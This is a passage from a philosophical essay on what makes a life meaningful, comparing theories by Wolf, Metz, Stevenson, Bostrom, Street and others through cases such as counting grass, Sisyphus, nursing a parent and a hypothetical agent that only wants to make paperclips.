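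Small benefits also add up. If a manufacturer's paperclips save a billion people ten seconds each, he has saved more than three hundred years of other people's time. A daughter who nurses her father for six years does a great deal for one man, but the total benefit isn't obviously larger. Still, most of us would be surprised to learn that the manufacturer's life was more meaningful than hers. Stevenson discusses a similar objection, modelled on the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. He also considers an objection based on the utility monster, an imaginary being that gets far more well-being from resources than anyone else does. If such a being adored paperclips, making them for it could be among the most meaningful things a person could do. Stevenson argues that neither objection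 succeeds.

Stevenson says that objections too deeply rooted for argument to remove concern a different way of evaluating lives. He thinks that subjectivists are describing fulfilment rather than meaning, and that other theorists have confused meaning with purpose or significance. So he could say that the solitary cellist's life is fulfilling but isn't meaningful for that reason. That may be right about some lives, but a rival could use the same strategy against him by saying that benefits to others make a life useful or morally good without making it meaningful. And the cellist's life impresses us partly because we think the music is worth playing well, not only because the cellist is fulfilled.

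In the Mail & Guardian (2010), Metz gave a different reason for doubting theories based on consequences. Most of us are very sure that rescuing thousands of Jewish children from the Warsaw Ghetto gave the rescuer's life great meaning. We are much less sure that the rescue will have extremely good consequences in the long run, since nobody knows what all the children's descendants will do. Metz concludes that we can't coherently think the meaning of the rescue consists in its long-run results. Stevenson's theory faces this problem if it counts every effect of a life, however remote. He could avoid it by counting only the people directly affected, but he would need to explain why the others don't matter.

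### Fundamental conditions of human life

Metz's own theory, which he summarises in Morioka's collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), is that a life is particularly meaningful to the extent that the person exercises reason in a robust and sophisticated way and directs it towards fundamental conditions of human existence. A condition is fundamental to something if it accounts for much else about that thing, as being H2O accounts for much of what water does.

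Metz gives examples at several levels. Our physical surroundings depend on space-time, gravity and light. Communication, socialisation and labour explain much of how our species developed. Practical reasoning and community largely explain the course societies take, and a person's character explains much about how she lives. A person can engage with these conditions by finding out what they are, protecting them, or expressing respect or appreciation for them.

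The theory is meant to give a single explanation of why people so often associate great meaning with morality, enquiry and art. A physicist who explains gravity meets its conditions clearly. Most work in a paperclip factory doesn't, even though labour is on Metz's list, because the workers are thinking about wire, not labour. A union organiser in the same factory who works out how to give workers more say over their shifts would have a better claim to meeting the conditions.

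Suppose a man uses delicate instruments and difficult mathematics to measure the strength of gravity beside every lamp post in Leeds. He is applying sophisticated reasoning to something fundamental, but he still resembles the grass-counter. Metz could answer that the man learns only the strength of gravity at many lamp posts, which doesn't explain much about gravity. That seems a good answer, and it shows that a fundamental subject isn't enough unless the results are also illuminating.

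The cello and the nursing are harder for Metz's theory to explain. A Bach suite isn't obviously about any of the conditions on his list, though a loose enough reading could connect it with communication or the life of a community. Helping a mother recover so that she can again decide how to live would presumably count as protecting her practical reasoning. But if she has advanced dementia, she will never reason in that way again, and washing her takes patience more than sophisticated thought. It's hard to believe that her daughter's care would therefore lose much of its meaning. Metz claims only that his theory captures common judgements better than existing rivals do, and he doesn't consider it perfect.

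### Bostrom's encompassing purpose

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose and machines look after everyone's welfare better than people could. If a purpose had to be useful or improve other people's lives, it seems that nobody there would have one. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, reports that Bostrom accepts a similar conclusion about Metz's theory, which Bostrom takes to require that people actually produce something of value.

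Bostrom offers a theory of his own, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Bostrom holds that a purpose P is the meaning of a person S's life if and only if it meets these conditions:

- P is encompassing for S.
- S has strong reason to embrace P.
- That reason comes from "a context of justification that is external to S's mundane existence".

Chace, another reviewer of the book, takes "encompassing" to mean that the purpose absorbs much of the person's time and energy, as the grass-counter's project does. Whether he has strong reason to embrace it depends on what reasons are. If desires give people reasons, as many subjectivists believe, he may have a very strong reason to count, since he wants nothing else as much. But this reason would come entirely from within his everyday existence, so the requirement of an external justification excludes him even on the view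 of reasons most favourable to him. This requirement plays much the same role as Wolf's requirement that his opinion not set the standard.

The conditions don't require the purpose to produce any good. Hammerton notes that, on Bostrom's theory, a person could have a meaningful life by virtuously loving and appreciating what is good, which she could do even better in utopia than now. The conditions also don't require a person to embrace her purpose, only to have reason to. A resentful missionary could perhaps satisfy them if her cause filled her days and she had excellent reason to believe in it, but Wolf would say that she lacked the love that meaning requires.

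The phrase "mundane existence" makes the theory hard to apply to a daughter who nurses her father. If the phrase covers her family ties, her reason for nursing him isn't external to her mundane existence, so the nursing can't be the meaning of her life. If it covers only her interests and habits, the nursing may qualify, because her father's need for care justifies it whatever she wants. Even on the stricter reading, the nursing could still add meaning to her life, because Bostrom is defining only *the* meaning of a person's life.

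### Six pursuits compared

The table applies all these tests to six pursuits. In it, the grass-counter and the stone-roller are as Rawls and Taylor describe them, the manufacturer sells clips to people who need them, and the cellist is a keen amateur. The philosophers mostly don't discuss these cases, so the verdicts are inferred from their tests.

| Test | Counting grass | Rolling a stone | Ordinary paperclip manufacture | Paperclips without limit | Playing the cello | Nursing a parent |
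|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good beyond the agent's own benefit | No | No | Yes | Only in that the clips are outside the maker | Yes, in the music | Yes |
| Worthwhile by a standard other than the agent's opinion | No | No | Yes, modestly | No, after the first clips | Yes | Yes |
| Useful | No | No | Yes | Only at first | Not very | Yes |
| Challenging | Slightly | No | Somewhat | Yes, perhaps endlessly | Yes | Sometimes |
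| Worth in proportion to effort | No, though he gives up little | No | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |
| Benefits others (Stevenson) | No | No | Yes, a little each | Only at first | If anyone listens | Yes |
| Engages with fundamental conditions (Metz) | No | No | Hardly | Only through the science it needs | Arguably | Probably |
| Meets Bostrom's conditions | No | No | Probably not | No | Perhaps | Depends on "mundane" |

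Counting grass and rolling a stone fail almost every test, so an objectivist can reject them without deciding which test is correct. The results are much more mixed for ordinary lives. Making paperclips does better than playing the cello on usefulness and benefit to others, although many people would expect the cello to add more meaning to a life. Few people would call nursing a parent meaningless, yet on several tests its result is doubtful or only partial. It would therefore be a mistake to require a purpose to pass every test in the table, or to rank purposes by how many tests they pass.

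Sisyphus fails Bostrom's conditions because the gods, though external to his mundane existence, made him roll the stone as a punishment, which doesn't give him strong reason to embrace the task. If the stone were secretly holding some necessary part of the world in place, and Sisyphus had reason to help, he might pass. Whether a task matters can therefore depend on facts that nobody could learn by watching the person do it.

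### An endless supply of difficult problems

The most awkward cell in the table is the one for challenge under paperclips without limit. Making a few boxes of clips is easy, but someone who wants as many as possible will run out of easily obtained metal, and then has to find more, invent ways of refining poor ores, design factories for places where none has ever operated, and eventually leave the planet. Each solution makes the next problem harder. Few human careers offer so much scope for developing one's abilities, and the work wouldn't have the monotony that makes Sisyphus's life bleak.

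That monotony matters to Metz. In the same collection, Hasko von Kriegstein describes how Metz uses the film *Groundhog Day*, whose hero keeps reliving one day and learns to fill it with more worthwhile activities. The day becomes very meaningful, but Metz thinks the hero's life would be less meaningful if he repeated that day for the rest of it than if he moved on to other things. The unlimited clip-maker does move on in one sense, since every decade of its work can be different. But its goal never changes, and it still fails the other tests. Another trillion clips won't be useful or benefit anyone, and they are out of all proportion to the effort.

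Golf suggests that an activity can be worthwhile even if its goal is worthless. Bostrom says in the interview that people could set themselves arbitrary goals to make activities possible, and that these activities may be valuable in themselves. Wolf thinks something similar about basketball. On this view, making paperclips would be a worthless goal, like getting a ball into a hole, but pursuing it could involve excellent engineering that is valuable in itself.

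But a golfer would refuse an offer to carry her ball to the hole, because she wants to play. Suppose a stranger offers the clip-maker a machine that will make every possible clip, with no more thinking required. If clips are his only final goal, he will accept at once. The engineering has been a nuisance to him all along, and its value has no connection with anything he cares about. He is then rather like the Sisyphus who doesn't know about the vultures, and Wolf would presumably say that the good in his work adds no meaning to his life.

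If he hesitates, he cares about more than clips. He might feel like a crossword enthusiast when someone reads out the answers. His life could then gain meaning from the engineering, but the engineering would be a second final goal, and the meaning would come from that goal rather than from the clips. Many people who work for companies with dull products are probably in this position.

A pure objectivist may think that the clip-maker's attitude doesn't matter. We don't think less of a theorem because the mathematician wanted the prize money, and if the clip-maker had to discover new physics to reach more metal, he would still have discovered it, whatever his motive. Metz's theory might give him some credit, since he would be using reason to learn about fundamental conditions. This seems right, but in these cases we admire the theorem and the physics. If the clip-maker solved only problems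 about clips, and nobody learned anything of wider interest from them, all that would be left to admire is the difficulty, and the blindfold grass-counter's task is difficult too.

Scale also matters. A weekend of golf uses few resources, but we might think differently of a golfer who flattened a country to build a longer course. We would object partly to the harm she did, but even if the country were empty, she would be devoting more to golf than it is worth.

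### What could set the standard

All these tests rely on judgements that some things are worth more than others. This raises the question of what makes them worth more, if not the agent's opinion.

One answer is that a purpose is objectively worthwhile if a community approves of it. This would explain why someone who alone values counting blades of grass is wrong, and it assumes nothing beyond people and their attitudes. But a town's approval wouldn't make the number of blades worth knowing. Wolf finds it hard to see why a group can give a thing real value by valuing it if one person can't, and she cites the history of art and of morals as evidence that whole societies can be mistaken.

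A more modest version of the idea survives this objection. Wolf cites Joseph Raz, who argues that some kinds of excellence depend on social practices and come into existence with them. Nobody could play brilliant chess before the game existed. Chess players created that kind of excellence, but they don't decide who has it, since applauding a blunder doesn't make it brilliant. Wolf expects new forms of value to keep appearing this way, as they have in the arts. It doesn't follow that every practice creates something valuable, and we can't use Raz's point to identify the ones that do.

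Wolf finds more promising the idea that a thing is valuable if an ideal judge would value it. This judge would be rational, perceptive, sensitive and knowledgeable enough to be what John Stuart Mill called "a competent judge". On this view, individuals and whole societies can be mistaken about value, since none of them is ideal. The view also fits how we behave when we are unsure whether a novel is good and ask people who have read widely and carefully.

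Wolf objects that the proposal is unsatisfactory on both of its possible readings. On the first, the ideal judge's response *makes* the thing valuable. But if something doesn't become valuable when a man, his friends and all his compatriots value it, why should it matter that an imaginary person would? On the second, the judge only *detects* value, as a thermometer detects heat. This may give us a good way of finding out what is valuable, but we still don't know what value is.

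A defender might answer the first objection by saying that the ideal judge merely lacks the ignorance and confusion of actual people. This isn't enough, because Rawls's grass-counter would choose a plan centred on counting even with full knowledge of the relevant facts, and so would still want to count after we corrected all his factual and logical errors. To get the verdict that counting isn't worth much, the defender has to make the judge "sensitive" as well, and it is difficult to explain what the judge should be sensitive to without mentioning the worth of things.

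The remaining candidate is value that exists in the world independently of anyone's responses. Wolf associates this idea with Plato and with G. E. Moore, who thought goodness was a non-natural property, roughly one the sciences could never discover or describe. She calls radically objective accounts "implausible and obscure", and her claim that people can be mistaken about value doesn't commit her to one.

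Metz's argument about the Warsaw Ghetto also applies here. He says we are far surer that the rescue gave the rescuer's life great meaning than that any non-natural properties exist. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure of the first and 30 per cent sure of the second. If great meaning required non-natural properties, she ought to be about as sure that they exist as of the meaning. So she can't be more than 31 per cent sure that meaning requires them.

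This is a good reason for her not to base her judgements about the rescue on Moore's theory, but it doesn't prove the theory false. In 1700, people were much surer that there was water in the well than that anything was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and they would have been right not to accept a theory that identified water with a compound of the two. That theory was still true, and people later found evidence for it, but nobody has said what the corresponding evidence about value would be.

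Metz prefers to identify meaning with something in the natural world, as his theory of fundamental conditions aims to do. If he is right, we can discover which lives are meaningful without settling whether Moore's properties exist. But a sceptic who agrees that gravity explains a great deal can still ask why engaging with it is a better use of a life than counting blades of grass. Metz answers by appealing to common judgements about enquiry, morality and art, but the sceptic is asking him to justify those judgements.

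Wolf admits she has no positive account of non-subjective value that satisfies her. She thinks this gives us more reason to be tentative about particular activities, such as cheerleading, ultimate Frisbee and analytic philosophy, and about whole categories, such as self-realisation and communion with nature. It gives us less reason to be tentative about the grass-counter, because most communities, and most people we would trust as judges, would be indifferent to his totals. But those judges are all human, with human needs and a human sense of what is boring.

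## Whether a different kind of agent could find meaning in such a goal

The odd lives all belong to human beings, and Sisyphus is human in every way that matters here. We can't easily put aside what we know about people when we read about one. Arpaly suspected that an adult who got full satisfaction from a goldfish would be depressed, or too badly hurt to try anything harder. We would have no grounds for that suspicion if the goldfish's owner were a creature that had never needed company or learning. Would its life still seem empty?

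### Indifference to Tuesdays

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends an agent much odder than the grass-counter. The example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about this. He knows the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thinks his preference is plainly irrational.

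Street disagrees, because she thinks reasons depend on the agent's own attitudes. On her view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she does would survive scrutiny in the light of the facts and everything else she values. She can still make mistakes, but only by standards she already accepts, as when she wants to keep her teeth but never brushes them. Street calls agents with bizarre values who make no such mistakes "ideally coherent eccentrics", and Rawls's grass-counter seems to be one.

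If these agents seem to be making some further mistake, Street thinks this is because we haven't imagined them properly. Her earlier paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), stresses how much evolution has shaped our values. If we had evolved as the social insects did, we would probably care much more about the group and less about ourselves. When we picture a man who is indifferent to Tuesdays, we tend to picture one of us with a single strange preference added, when we should picture a creature whose whole history made it that way.

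*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises Street's argument, describes her two versions of the case. In one, the man's indifference ends when Tuesday begins. He books the operation on Monday and desperately tries to cancel it on Tuesday, so he is in conflict with himself. In the other, he remains indifferent even while the pain is happening. Street calls this second agent Indy. Because of a peculiar evolutionary past, his psychology changes in a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, much as a monk might from the heat of burning coals. He doesn't dread painful Tuesdays beforehand or regret them afterwards. It is much harder to say what is wrong with Indy's attitude than with the first man's.

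But Indy may not be the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one morning that he no longer minded pain, and infer that it must be Tuesday. So he seems to care about how pain affects him, and the day of the week is incidental. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* therefore offers him a choice between moderate pain on Wednesday and intense pain on Tuesday, when he will have been tricked into thinking it is Wednesday and so can't detach himself from the pain. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, while choosing Tuesday would make him look as irrational as Parfit's man.

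This is a good objection. When we imagine an agent that loves an arbitrary goal, the details that make the agent intelligible may do so by giving it a familiar reason to pursue the goal. We could easily understand creatures that evolved to count blades of grass because a falling count was a sign of drought, but then their counting would be useful. A proper test needs an agent that values the goal for its own sake and would still value it if nothing else came of it.

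A clip-maker that isn't a person, and whose only final goal is that there be more paperclips, differs from Parfit's man. He minds suffering in general but makes an exception for future Tuesdays that he can't justify, and this exception looks like a mistake. The clip-maker makes no such exception, because it never cared about anything else for its own sake. So someone could think that Parfit's man is irrational but the clip-maker isn't.

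### The realist's reply

Realists about reasons think we have reasons that our attitudes don't create. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the Tuesday man to people who postpone an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. The delay, he said, won't make the ordeal "any less painful, or any less ours". The same is true of its falling on a Tuesday. On this view, the ordeal's pain gives the man a reason to avoid it, whether or not he cares now, and the date gives him no reason to do anything.

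Parfit developed the point in *On What Matters* (2011). Suppose you know something will cause you agony later, but even after ideal reflection, you have no present desire to avoid it and no other aim it would frustrate. Parfit thinks you obviously have a reason to avoid the agony, but you would have none if reasons depended only on your present attitudes. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer, 2020) treats this as a general problem for subjectivists, who seem unable to account for our intuitions about future reasons.

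Street has to say that an agent who really had no such concern would have no reason to avoid the agony. This is hard to accept, perhaps partly because we know the person will hate the agony when it arrives. Pain that nobody minded before, during or after it would be more like Indy's pain, and most of us are less sure what to say about that.

For this reason, the argument from agony doesn't settle much about clips. The Tuesday man will later wish he had chosen differently, whereas the clip-maker will look back on its trillion clips and wish only that there were more. A realist will say that the clip-maker still has no reason to make them, because nothing about a bent piece of wire makes it worth having for its own sake. If the badness of agony gives us reasons whatever we care about, then Street is wrong that all reasons come from the agent's attitudes, and we can't dismiss the realist's claim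 about clips just because it appeals to something other than attitudes. But the realist would still need to show that clips have no worth, and seems to have only an intuition to support this. Street can reply that we would expect to have this intuition whether or not it was true, because valuing wire for its own sake never helped our ancestors have more children.

Street's view is about reasons and implies nothing about meaning by itself, but it does when combined with some of the subjectivist theories above. Calhoun, for example, requires the agent to judge, rightly or wrongly, that it has good reason to value its goal. If Street is right and the clip-maker has thought carefully, that judgement is true.

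### Neither deluded nor diminished

Wolf could think of only two explanations for how anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the person was deluded or something had dulled his mind. But an agent like Street's eccentrics could find it fulfilling without either being true.

Suppose that the clip-maker understands its situation perfectly. It knows that nobody needs the clips, and it doesn't believe that they have some hidden worth that would justify making them if it stopped wanting to. It can also predict, as well as any critic could, which novels we will admire and which lives we will call wasted. So it isn't deluded about what it is doing, and nothing has dulled its mind. The gods' drug took away Sisyphus's ability to see how tedious his work was, but the clip-maker never had a sense of tedium to lose. It can compare its work with any alternative we describe, and it doesn't prefer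 any of them.

We can say some of this about the grass-counter too, but he is human, so we keep suspecting that he is hiding from something. We have no such suspicion about the clip-maker, so we can't use it as a reason for doubt.

Wolf could reply that the clip-maker is diminished after all, because it is blind to value. A man who has been colour-blind from birth hasn't lost anything either, but he still can't see that the berries are red. However, we can prove to him that he is missing something, because other people can consistently sort socks that look the same to him into the same two piles, and instruments will confirm the difference. The clip-maker can sort novels into the ones we admire and the ones we don't, but it has no inclination to care which pile a novel is in. We may call this blindness if we are already sure that the novels have a worth that anyone ought to care about, but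 the case gives us no separate evidence that they do.

She could also deny that the clip-maker's life has meaning because it isn't fulfilled in her sense, since it doesn't see clips as good independently of its own liking. This seems consistent, but she has also accepted that love can sometimes take the place of fulfilment, and the clip-maker seems to love clips in at least Frankfurt's sense.

So the third possibility removes an explanation of what is wrong with loving a worthless thing, but it doesn't show that such love gives a life meaning. An objectivist can agree that the clip-maker is clear-headed and intelligent and still say that its life has no meaning because clips aren't worth much.

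### Whether it would have any use for worth

The clip-maker might reasonably ask why it should mind this verdict. Wolf traced our interest in worth to our habit of looking at ourselves from the outside, our need to think well of ourselves and our wish not to be alone. An agent could look at itself from the outside, in the sense of knowing how others see it, without needing to think well of itself or wishing not to be alone. It would then learn that human beings think its life pointless, but would treat this only as a fact about human beings.

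Thomas (2018), in *Can Only Human Lives Be Meaningful?*, distinguishes whether a life has meaning from whether that meaning benefits the agent. He imagines a man who spends his days drinking beer in front of the television and cares only about his own pleasure. After the man dies, his blood turns out to contain the cure for a terrible disease and saves millions of people. Thomas thinks these effects made the man's life meaningful. But if the man had said that he didn't want such meaning and wouldn't appreciate it, Thomas can't see what we could say to convince him that it benefited him. He thinks it more plausible that meaning is good for us only to the extent that we want it or would appreciate it.

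If so, the absence of meaning might be no loss to the clip-maker. A man who doesn't play chess is, strictly speaking, a weak player, but he has no reason to be upset about it. An objectivist could accept the comparison and say that a life can lack meaning without its owner having any reason to care. But meaning is supposed to be a good that a life can have. If the clip-maker isn't missing anything good, the judgment that its life lacks meaning is much less interesting.

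The objectivist can instead insist that meaning is good for any agent, even one that doesn't care about it at all. Some people believe something similar about knowledge or friendship, and think a contented hermit is missing out even if he denies it. That belief is plausible partly because we suspect the hermit would enjoy friendship if he tried it. We don't have this reason to think the clip-maker is missing out by not writing symphonies, because it wouldn't enjoy writing them unless doing so led to more paperclips.

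### The pebble-sorters

It helps to imagine a whole people with an arbitrary goal, since a solitary agent may seem too peculiar to teach us much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, imagined one in his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). His creatures care passionately about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They can't say what makes a heap correct, and nobody remembers how they came to care. Their philosophers all agree that sorting pebbles is the meaning of their lives, and that the only good reason to eat is to sort more pebbles.

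They agree that small heaps of 23 or 29 are correct, but they don't always agree about larger ones. Long ago, a great leader made a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers made many more. Over the centuries, educated opinion turned against heaps of 91, and the people eventually scattered them all, including the leader's original, which he had made from precious stones. Much later, two countries fought a terrible war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103.

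The creatures can't quite put the rule into words, but the reader can see that a heap is correct if the number of pebbles in it is prime, meaning that no whole numbers divide it except itself and 1. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 pebbles are incorrect, because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103.

Wolf wanted a standard of worth that doesn't depend on the opinion of the person pursuing the goal, or even of everyone in a society. The pebble-sorters have such a standard, since the great leader and all his followers were wrong about 91 and would have been wrong even if nobody had ever found out. Their history even looks like moral progress. Yet their goal still seems arbitrary to us, because we can't see why anyone should care whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime. So a standard that people can get wrong isn't enough. It must also measure something worth caring about, and we still need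 to work out what that is.

Yudkowsky himself was interested in whether the pebble-sorters disagree with us, and in essays from the same period he argued that they don't. Our questions about what is good are about things like happiness, love, fairness and freedom, while their questions about what is correct are about prime numbers, so neither group is mistaken about the other's subject. The pebble-sorters know, or could easily learn, what we mean by "good", but they would rather have prime heaps.

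An opponent could appeal to Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised in the early 1990s. They imagine a planet whose people use the word "good" much as we do, to praise actions and decide what to do, but whose judgements follow a different moral theory. Most of us would say that we and these people disagree about what is good, not that both sides are right because they mean different things by the word. Perhaps, then, the pebble-sorters mean by "correct" roughly what we mean by "good", and have a false theory of it.

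That seems persuasive for the people on Twin Earth, who care about much the same things as we do but weigh them differently, and less so for the pebble-sorters. We could discuss promises with someone from Twin Earth and hope to change his mind. If we told a pebble-sorter about suffering, it would care only about how many pebbles were involved. We might still come into conflict with the pebble-sorters if we wanted to build a hospital out of their pebbles, but we could fight over the pebbles without disagreeing about anything, as two dogs can fight over a bone.

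On Yudkowsky's view, when the pebble-sorters' philosophers call sorting the meaning of their lives, what the pebble-sorters have is something other than meaning, which they prize as highly as we prize meaning. A human can therefore truly say that prime heaps add no meaning to a life, even though a pebble-sorter can truly say that poetry produces no correct heaps. This view may resemble subjectivism, but the subjectivist wants to say that the pebble-sorters' lives have the very thing we look for in ours.

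Even by human standards, though, some of their lives would be far from empty. The philosopher who exhibited the two heaps ended a war. Others make heaps that bring joy to their neighbours, teach children to sort, or discover facts about large numbers. As we saw with basketball, people who share a goal of no special value can create valuable things around it, but a clip-maker that works alone can't gain meaning this way.

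### Dogs, apes and intentional action

Animals are real agents unlike us, and a few philosophers have recently asked whether their lives can have meaning. Purves and Delon (2017), in *Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals*, think that many can. They propose that a life has meaning if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It contributes to a finally valuable state of affairs, either by causing it or by being part of it.
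- One of the agent's intentional actions is what causes that state of affairs or is part of it.

The condition about intentional action is meant to exclude people who benefit others without doing anything. Purves and Delon imagine an heir who has spent his whole life in a vegetative state while his lawyers give his money to charity. If he died, a miserly brother would inherit it, so his survival saves millions of people, but Purves and Delon don't think this makes his life meaningful. They say the same of Viktor Frankl's example of an ape that researchers puncture repeatedly to produce a serum.

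Animals seem able to meet both conditions. New Caledonian crows make tools out of twigs to reach food. In the Bossou region of Guinea, chimpanzees have to cross busy roads, and researchers have seen adult males go to the front and back to protect the females and young in the middle. The chimpanzees probably can't reflect on their reasons, but people don't always do so either. If someone hears a cry for help and pulls a child out of a pond before she has time to think, she has surely done something meaningful.

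Purves and Delon realise that intentional action isn't quite enough to add meaning to a life. If a member of the audience had stood up to find the toilet and accidentally stopped the bullet meant for Lincoln, this wouldn't have made his life more meaningful. Alexander Fleming didn't intend to discover an antibiotic either, yet the discovery did add meaning to his life. Purves and Delon suggest that the difference is effort, since Fleming spent weeks growing the mould and confirming what it did.

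A clip-maker easily meets the condition about action, and it works very hard, at least if effort means how much an agent does rather than how tired it gets. Its love of clips is irrelevant, because Purves and Delon don't require fulfilment. But making clips gives its life meaning only if a world with more clips is finally valuable. Purves and Delon deliberately offer no theory of final value, and give only the example of someone enjoying happiness that he deserves. If clips have no final value, their theory implies that making them adds no meaning to a life. But if the clip-maker spent years developing a new alloy, and other people used it to make artificial hips, its life would gain some meaning, as Fleming's did, even if it never thought about hips. Wolf would deny this, as she did in the case of the vultures.

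They also object that Metz's theory is too narrow, because it seems to imply that a highly intelligent alien could have a meaningful life only by directing its reason towards the conditions of *human* existence. They suggest that the theory might describe how humans find meaning, while other species find it in other ways. Animals, for example, might find it by contributing to the flourishing of others. This suggestion is more inclusive than Metz's own theory, but it changes only what a creature must do to connect with something valuable. It still assumes that others' flourishing is valuable, so it doesn't help to show that a clip-maker could find meaning in making paperclips.

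### Two kinds of meaning

Thomas agrees that animals can have meaningful lives, but thinks Purves and Delon make it too difficult. He discusses two dogs, Smoky and Laika. Smoky, who belonged to an American corporal in the Second World War, once ran a telegraph wire through a 70-foot pipe under an airfield, which spared hundreds of men three days of digging in danger from enemy bombs. Laika was a Moscow stray whom the Soviet space programme sent into orbit, where she died. Her flight provided important information. Because it owed little to any effort of hers, her life would fail the test of intentional action, but Thomas still thinks her life was meaningful.

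He explains this by saying that we use "meaningful" for at least two features of a life. One is purposefulness, or the deliberate pursuit of some goal, and the other is significance, or contributing to something of great value. Either is enough for a life to have a genuine kind of meaning. Smoky's life had both, while Laika's perhaps had only significance.

The clip-maker could hardly be more purposeful, so if purposefulness is enough for one kind of meaning, its life has an enormous amount of it. But Thomas allows that we might also require the goal not to be trivial, which he points out would exclude Sisyphus. He doesn't say whether we should. On his theory, then, making paperclips gives the clip-maker's life this kind of meaning only if we leave that requirement out, and whether to leave it out depends on how we answer the question we started with.

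Even without the extra condition, showing that the clip-maker's life is meaningful in Thomas's sense would establish little, because it would show only that the life is purposeful. Wolf can agree that Sisyphus has a purpose, in the sense of a goal he pursues, because she means something else when she says that his life is missing something. She could let Thomas use "meaningful" for purposefulness without giving up anything she cares about.

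Significance raises the opposite problem, because it doesn't require an agent. Thomas accepts that a shovel could have a meaningful existence if someone used it to save his family from a murderer. By the same reasoning, a paperclip could have one if someone used it to open a jammed door in a fire, even if the machine that made it had a meaningless existence. Purves and Delon consider this sort of result absurd. Thomas replies that we do talk this way, and quotes an astronomy writer's remark that no star but the Sun has "a meaningful effect on our lives". But "meaningful" here only means large enough to notice, as in "a meaningful pay rise", so the example doesn't show that a star can have the kind of meaning people fear their own lives lack.

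### Living according to one's nature

Hauskeller's *Living like a Dog* gives the account most favourable to the clip-maker. He rejects Wolf's appeal to an impartial standpoint because everyone who looks at a life does so from a particular standpoint. Even if all the rest of us thought your life was pointless, that would only be our view, not an impartial one.

Hauskeller allows that we may have grounds for criticising a human being who could do more and lives like a dog, but "for a dog to live like a dog is perfectly fine". On his view, an animal's life has meaning when the animal lives as its nature equips it to live, and loses that meaning when something prevents this. His example is the panther in Rilke's poem, which has paced behind the bars of a Paris zoo for so long that it no longer sees a world beyond them. The panther can feel that its life has lost its point, and Hauskeller thinks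 that only beings who can experience such a loss can have meaningful lives.

This is the first account on which changing the kind of agent makes a real difference. A man who makes paperclips all day for no reason neglects most of his abilities, but a creature whose nature is to make paperclips neglects nothing. If we took away its wire, it might be like the panther. If it can feel that loss, its life with the wire has meaning. If it feels nothing, its life, like a thermostat's, is neither meaningful nor meaningless.

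Hauskeller adds that an agent's purposes must be its own. He thinks that assigning a purpose to a dog makes its life less meaningful, because it leaves less room for the dog's own purposes. This is convincing for a dog, which already has other purposes. But a paperclip-maker designed to love paperclips from the beginning has nothing else it would rather do, so it is hard to say what the assigned purpose would displace.

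The main weakness of his account is that it barely distinguishes a meaningful life from a life worth living. He worries that if an animal's life has no meaning, we could destroy it without loss. But this doesn't follow if meaning is only one of the goods a life can have. A dog that runs, sniffs and sleeps in the sun has a life well worth living because it enjoys these things, and we have strong reasons not to kill it even if none of them gives its life meaning. So the panther's misery may show that confinement is terrible for panthers without showing that freedom gave their lives meaning. Nor does the lack of an impartial standpoint show that every judgement is equally good, since a judgement made from a particular standpoint can still be right, as an astronomer's can.

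### Three ways to make room for other agents

These accounts make it tempting to say that worth is "relative", but this could mean several things, and they have different consequences for paperclips.

Worth could be relative to each individual, so that something is worth pursuing for an agent if it fits that agent's values. This is close to Street's view of reasons. Making paperclips would then be worthwhile for the clip-maker, but its strange nature would be irrelevant. Counting blades of grass would also be worthwhile for the grass-counter, as would rolling stones for a Sisyphus who loves doing so, provided their values are coherent. Anyone who finds the clip-maker's life meaningful for this reason should therefore also accept Richard Taylor's original view of Sisyphus.

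What is worth doing could instead depend on the kind of being that does it. Martela's subjectivism, which ties value to evolved human dispositions, suggests something like this for our own species, and so does Hauskeller's remark about dogs. On this view, making paperclips can be worthwhile for a being whose nature is to make them, even though a human who makes them for their own sake is wasting his life. This explains why many people feel more tolerant of such a being than of the human.

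It is difficult, though, to say what kind a clip-maker belongs to. Dogs share a long history and a recognisable way of life, so we can tell when a dog is doing badly as a dog. If somebody builds a single clip-maker, its kind has one member and its nature is whatever the builder made it want. The view about kinds then has the same implications as the view about individuals. Rawls says that it is the grass-counter's nature to enjoy only counting, so the grass-counter could also claim to be the only member of his kind. To reject this claim, we would have to say that he belongs to the human kind because of his ancestry, and it isn't clear why ancestry should determine what is worthwhile for him.

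Worth might instead be the same for everyone, with agents differing only in what they can appreciate. A dog can't appreciate a string quartet, and we can't blame it for this or expect it to listen. Its life might have meaning through the things it can appreciate, such as the safety of its puppies. The same might be true of an alien with senses and interests unlike ours. But on this view, paperclips still couldn't give an agent's life meaning. If the clip-maker can appreciate nothing except clips, it can't appreciate anything that could give its life meaning, which may be bad luck but isn't its fault. Yudkowsky's view of the pebble-sorters has the same result for a different reason. He thinks that "good" refers to the same things whoever is speaking to us, and that the pebble-sorters are pursuing something else.

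Making paperclips might still be meaningful if agents differ in what they can appreciate, because we may be the ones failing to appreciate paperclips. Hauskeller quotes William James, who wondered what a fox terrier must think of a man who sits motionless reading a novel when he could be out throwing sticks. We are just as insensible to the dog's delight in bones under hedges, and James advised trusting the side that feels more.

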